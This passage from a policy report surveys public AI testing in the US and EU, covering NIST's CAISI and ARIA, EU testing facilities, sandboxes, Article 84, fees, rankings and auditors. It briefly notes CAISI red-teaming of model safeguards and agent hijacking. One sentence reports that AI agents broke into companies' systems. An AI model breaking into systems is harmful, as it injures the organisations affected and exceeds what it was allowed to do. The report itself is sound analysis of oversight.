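Its successor may have better prospects. Democrats won both houses in November, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that received the bill, published principles for AI legislation that include a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). President Trump would still have to sign any bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

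According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee approved a separate bill in June 2026 that would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests the most advanced models, into law and authorise funding for it. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A law would make the centre harder to redirect than it was in June 2025, when the commerce secretary renamed what was then the AI Safety Institute and gave it a new mission without a vote in Congress.

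### What the White House asked NIST to do

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. It has more than 90 recommendations, and over 25 of them name NIST.

The plan recommended that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds where researchers could try out new AI systems in secure, realistic settings and bring them to market. These testbeds would mainly help people develop products. For measurement, the plan separately recommended that NIST support the science of evaluating AI and publish guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations.

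It also recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. Anyone could still compare error rates between groups without these references, but staff may hesitate to propose a new fairness test when the White House has told their agency to drop these terms. Companies that tested for fairness because the framework encouraged it may also find it easier to stop.

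The plan also asked NIST to check whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and CAISI has since published such an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. This also tests for bias, but a public host can do it well without testing whether a model gives worse advice to some users than to others.

### The division of work inside NIST

CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) run most of NIST's AI testing. CAISI measures what leading models can do in areas such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and how easily attackers can hijack AI agents. ITL runs ARIA and a programme that evaluates AI-generated text, images, video and code. Its stated aims are to change how people measure the trustworthiness of AI and to help the United States "dominate" technical standards.

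CAISI and ARIA also differ in their access to models. CAISI has agreements with leading AI companies that let it test models before and after release. The companies waive their usual terms of service so that CAISI staff can try to break the models' safeguards. ARIA's pilot depended on AI applications that five organisations voluntarily submitted.

The part of NIST with the best access to leading models does not include fairness among its focus areas, while the part with a broader interest in trustworthiness depends on volunteers. AITE may eventually narrow this gap if companies submit their best models and someone supplies good fairness tests.

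CAISI's agreements also provide for sharing evaluation results confidentially, so companies can improve their safeguards. Confidentiality makes sense for security, since publishing a working attack before the company fixes the weakness would help attackers. It would be much harder to justify for fairness. If a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English, those people would benefit from knowing.

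### Has fairness work shrunk?

NIST's March 2026 overview of its AI work, a presentation to an advisory committee, does not use the words "fairness" or "bias", and it mentions diversity only in the recommendation to remove it from the risk framework. None of AITE's first three tests compares groups of people. ARIA's original design included fairness as one of its dimensions, but its published scores omit it.

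Most of the evidence to the contrary comes from face recognition. NIST still publishes false match rates for 50 groups, and in December 2025 it produced new slides explaining them. Its measurement web page still lists bias as under investigation. In September 2026 it published the ARIA manual, which other organisations could use to build a fairness test.

Some of the decline in fairness testing also began before the change of president in January 2025. TREC's Fair Ranking track ended in 2022. Between June and August 2024, ARIA's planners dropped their research question about demographic groups. There had also never been much fairness testing outside face recognition and search that a new administration could cut.

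NIST seems to have dropped fairness from its new plans more than from its established tests. Several years of staff and budget figures for fairness work would be firmer evidence, but the presentation includes neither.

### Europe's testing facilities

The EU's largest investment in this area is in four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for health, farming, manufacturing, and cities. The European Commission announced in *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions* (2023) that the EU would pay €110 million over five years, half of the total. National governments and other partners supply the rest. The facilities test nearly market-ready products in realistic settings, such as hospitals and farms.

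TEF-Health, the health facility, has a budget of €60 million and brings together 52 partners at 32 sites in ten countries. The partners include hospitals, universities and national measurement institutes, and the Charité hospital in Berlin coordinates them. The project runs from January 2023 to December 2027, according to EBRAINS's *TEF-Health*. Its budget averages about €12 million a year, eight times TREC's annual cost, but only about €230,000 a year for each partner.

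Many of the services are relevant to robustness or fairness. TEF-Health's *Virtual services* lists 77 that customers can use remotely, including a test of AI systems' cybersecurity by LNE, the French national measurement institute. TEF-Health's *AI Evaluation* describes a Belgian partner's evaluation of medical AI, which considers differences between subpopulations, sources of bias and uncertainty. The research organisation VITO offers fairness and bias assessments, according to TEF-Health's *Belgian Node Brochure* (2026).

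Customers have a lot of control over these tests. According to TEF-Health, LNE's full evaluation can include robustness, "depending of the needs" of the company. A company that suspects its software will fail on images from older scanners could buy the basic version instead.

The public also learns less than it does from NIST's face recognition tests. One of LNE's clients was Median Technologies, a French company whose software analyses MRI images to help diagnose cancer. EBRAINS's *Service Provider’s Pitches #1* describes how LNE advised the company on its quality management and documents, then evaluated the software on validated data, but it gives no robustness or bias scores. Confidential results may still lead to better products, but hospitals can't use them to compare products, and other researchers can't use them to improve the tests.

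The facilities could contribute more by publishing their methods. TEF-Health's plans include reference metrics for algorithms and, from 2028, published standards for AI in medical devices. The cities facility's *AI Assessment Catalogue* includes FAIRGAME, an open-source tool for testing language models for bias. Anyone can examine the tool, even if its users keep their results private.

### Regulatory sandboxes

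The AI Act requires each EU country to have at least one regulatory sandbox, its own or one shared with other countries. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it by a year. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most general AI models, may also set up an EU-wide sandbox, which would give priority to smaller companies.

Each company takes part for a limited time. The plan it agrees on with the authority can include tests with real users. If the system uses personal data, data protection officials must help supervise.

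Between October 2025 and April 2026, companies and regulators tried out procedures on real cases in EUSAiR, an EU project supported by the European Commission. Germany took part and also ran a simulation, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from the country's network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur.

Other countries may struggle even with the extra year, because a country cannot supervise a sandbox without a working authority. Member states had to name the authorities responsible for the AI Act by August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that seven months later, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority that was not on the list.

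It is also unclear how many companies will want to take part. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies several reasons not to. Companies may worry about revealing confidential information to a regulator. The sandbox does not relax the rules for them, and finishing it does not create a legal presumption that their product complies with the AI Act, so a company could spend months in a sandbox and still have to go through the ordinary product checks.

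Following a harmonised standard does create that presumption, so Ahern expects some companies to prefer it. But those standards are late, which makes the sandbox more attractive for now. The July 2026 regulation makes the sandbox less attractive by allowing real-world tests of more kinds of high-risk products outside it.

Ahern also warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies look for the country with the most convenient interpretation of the law. The European Commission has drafted common rules for the sandboxes, which should help limit this if national authorities apply them consistently.

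Financial regulators' experience with sandboxes is only mildly encouraging. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology (fintech) in 2016, and about 70% of EU countries had opened one by 2024. Ahern cites evidence that investment in fintech companies tends to rise after a country opens a sandbox, but findings on competition are mixed and there has been little research on effectiveness. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time for the few companies they admit. None of this shows whether a sandbox makes a product more robust or fair.

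### Article 84 and the missing regulators' laboratory

Testing facilities and sandboxes mainly serve companies. Regulators also need somewhere to test products already on sale, especially when the maker does not want them tested.

Under *Article 84* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These would test products for regulators, develop new methods and give independent technical advice. Under *Recital 152*, their purpose is to support enforcement and strengthen the capacities of EU countries.

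In 2024 the Commission offered €1.5 million for a two-year pilot. According to the terms in EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, the future facilities should work only for public authorities, so they would not depend on fees from the companies whose products they test. The pilot should produce a validated set of tests and tools, training material for regulators, and recommendations for a permanent service. DevelopmentAid's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024) lists the grant as awarded.

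The Commission does not appear to have designated any structure by early December 2026. If the two-year pilot began in early 2025, its recommendations would be due in early 2027, so waiting for them may be reasonable. The four facilities for companies have almost 150 times as much money as the pilot for regulators, partly because a pilot costs less than a network of hospitals and farms. But a European regulator that doubts a company's robustness claims still has no EU laboratory dedicated to checking them.

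Supervision of the largest models also depends on a small team. The Commission gained the power to demand access to these models in August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The preamble to the July regulation calls for more permanent experts at the AI Office but leaves the funding to the normal budget process.

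### Companies that stay away

Most public testing is voluntary. Companies choose whether to enter NIST's face recognition test or a European sandbox. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House kept its new framework for testing advanced models voluntary, even though AI agents had broken into companies' systems weeks earlier.

Suppose ten companies each sell a hiring tool, and four of the tools are unfair. Each company tests its own tool privately before deciding whether to enter a public test, and the four with unfair tools stay out. The published results will then show only the six fair tools. Even if every score is correct, readers would underestimate how common unfair tools are on the market.

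NIST's rule of publishing every face recognition result only partly prevents this, because a company can still test its system privately first and never enter. A host could also list the companies that declined an invitation.

Buyers have more power than hosts to make companies take part in testing. If a police force or a hospital buys only products with recent public test results, companies that want its business have to get their products tested. The British Home Office used this influence when it commissioned an independent test of software the police were already using. The TEST AI Act would not make testing compulsory, but agencies could later write its standards into their contracts.

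Regulators can also require tests that a company has not volunteered for. The Commission's power to demand access to large models would allow such tests, as would the planned Article 84 structures, but neither has a long enough record to judge.

### Hosts with a stake in the result

A host that doesn't sell AI can still have an interest in the outcome, because it may buy the product, promote the industry or earn fees from the company whose product it tests.

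| Host | Possible conflict of interest | Main safeguard | How well it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, face recognition | Government agencies supply photographs and also buy such software | Public rules, and all results under developers' names | Well: NIST published large gaps between groups |
| NIST, CAISI | Mission to promote American AI | Some joint tests with the UK | Partly: it reported weaknesses to American companies, but some results stay confidential |
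| Homeland Security, Maryland tests | The department uses such cameras and software | Many combinations tested, with results by group | Partly: outsiders learned of the problems but not the vendors' names |
| UK Home Office and NPL | The department oversees the police who use the software | A separate measurement institute runs the test | Partly: NPL found the bias, but the Home Office published the report 21 months after the first results |
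| TEF-Health | Customers pay, and partners may advise and test the same company | Independent advisory board and published pricing rules | Unclear: few public results |
| EU sandboxes | One authority may both help companies and enforce the law | Agreed plan, with data protection officials involved | Too early to say |
| Article 84 structures | Few, if they serve only public authorities | No company customers | Untested: none appears to exist yet |

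The safeguards have worked best where the host decided on publication before it knew the results. A contract could prevent delays like the Home Office's by setting a publication date before testing starts, with an exception for security weaknesses the vendor has not yet fixed.

Another concern is that an organisation that has helped a company prepare its documents, as LNE did for Median Technologies, may be reluctant to conclude that the company's product is poor. There is no evidence that this happened with LNE, and combining advice with testing is convenient for a small company. But the AI Act requires the bodies that formally assess high-risk products to be independent of the companies that make them, and testing facilities would be more credible if the staff who gave advice did not also run the tests.

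### Fees and access

Testing a medical product takes clinical data and specialists, which a start-up may not be able to afford. TEF-Health therefore gives small and medium-sized companies discounts, and some of its services are free. Larger companies pay market rates. According to TEF-Health, prices vary by "node", a group of partners usually within one country.

In France, the Health Data Hub's *TEF Health Call 2026* (2026) offers selected small companies free help designing and running validation studies. But the value of this help counts as state aid, which EU law limits to stop governments giving their own companies an unfair advantage. One set of discount terms from TEF-Health excludes companies that have received more than €300,000 in such aid over three years. A start-up that had already received €280,000 in grants could accept only about €20,000 worth of free testing before reaching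 the limit.

Under Portugal's national rules, discounts are only for companies established there, according to TEF-Health, so a Slovak start-up testing its software on Portuguese patients might have to pay more than a local competitor. Portugal accepts products at technology readiness level 4, roughly a prototype that works in a laboratory, while other terms require level 6, a prototype that works in a realistic setting. A company that discovers at level 6 that its training data included too few elderly patients may have to redo a lot of expensive work.

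Academics and patient groups face another problem, which is that TEF-Health accepts research organisations only as developers of AI products. A researcher who wants to check somebody else's product, or study whether two hospitals' bias tests agree, doesn't fit that description. Outside researchers like these did some of the most useful work on benchmarks, including the studies that found faults in CrowS-Pairs and Humanity's Last Exam.

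American hosts offer outsiders more ways to take part. Anyone can download Dioptra, and AITE invites outside organisations to contribute tests. CAISI shares benchmarks and data with partners such as Carnegie Mellon University and the research organisation RAND, and more than 290 organisations belong to NIST's AI consortium. But none of these arrangements lets a university choose a commercial model and have the government test it.

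A host could reserve a small share of its computing time, perhaps 5%, for such requests and let an outside panel choose among them. The results would be especially useful for developing tests because the applicants would have no product to sell.

### Advertised ranks

A high rank in a government test is good advertising, so companies quote the tables in which they do best. If a host publishes ten tables, up to ten companies can truthfully claim first place. Corsight's claim of equal false match rates, described earlier, was similarly selective, covering only some of the groups in NIST's results.

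A rank may also be a poor guide to the product a customer buys. A company can enter its newest algorithm while its customers still use an older one, or set a different threshold in the product than in the test. The order near the top of a long table may also be mostly due to chance.

TREC has the strictest safeguard, a condition of participation that forbids advertising based on the results. This helps explain why competitors have been willing to discuss their failures there. A complete ban would work less well for face recognition, because a police force needs to know how the products compare. A better rule would let companies quote a result only if they also give the software version, the date, the threshold and a link to the full table. The host could also group systems whose scores it cannot reliably tell apart, so eight companies might share first place.

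### When the grant ends

Much of the funding for testbeds is temporary. The TEF-Health project ends in December 2027. The EUSAiR pilots have already ended, and the Article 84 pilot is funded for only two years. GARD ended in 2024, and the future of Armory now depends on a contractor and its military customers.

TEF-Health intends to keep operating from 2028, and it may be able to charge higher fees. If it had to replace its whole budget of €12 million a year with fees averaging €20,000 per service, it would need 600 full-price customers a year. The number could be lower because some of the current budget pays for setting up services, but small companies would also lose their discounts. LNE applies the subsidy directly to its prices, so its customers would notice immediately if the money stopped.

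Relying on fees would also change what the facility tests. Companies will pay for a report that helps them get a product approved, but they have less reason to pay for checking whether two laboratories get the same bias score, or for updating a test their product has already passed.

A permanent agency makes a testbed more stable but does not fully protect it. NIST has run TREC since 1992 but has closed individual contests within it. CAISI has offices and programmes that look permanent, but no law establishes it, and the TEST AI Act would create duties without a budget. EU countries, by contrast, are legally required to keep their sandboxes open, but could give them too few staff to be useful.

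A host could prepare for the end of a grant by setting aside money to archive its data, software and results. For a €60 million project, even 1% would be €600,000, which could pay a small team for a few years to fix errors and warn users when a test is out of date.

### The auditors' demand for tests

A new group of customers may soon need public tests. On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

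An auditor does not need to test a model to check whether a company followed its own procedures. But to check a claim about robustness or fairness, the auditor needs a test that the company did not choose. A public host could provide one, along with hidden data and software that other auditors could use. If all six auditors ran the same test, their results would be much easier to compare.

The public hosts may not be ready for them. AITE plans to accept very few new models in its first phase and has no fairness test yet. ARIA's manual is available now, but an auditor who follows it has to design the test and recruit the participants, and the audited company pays for both.
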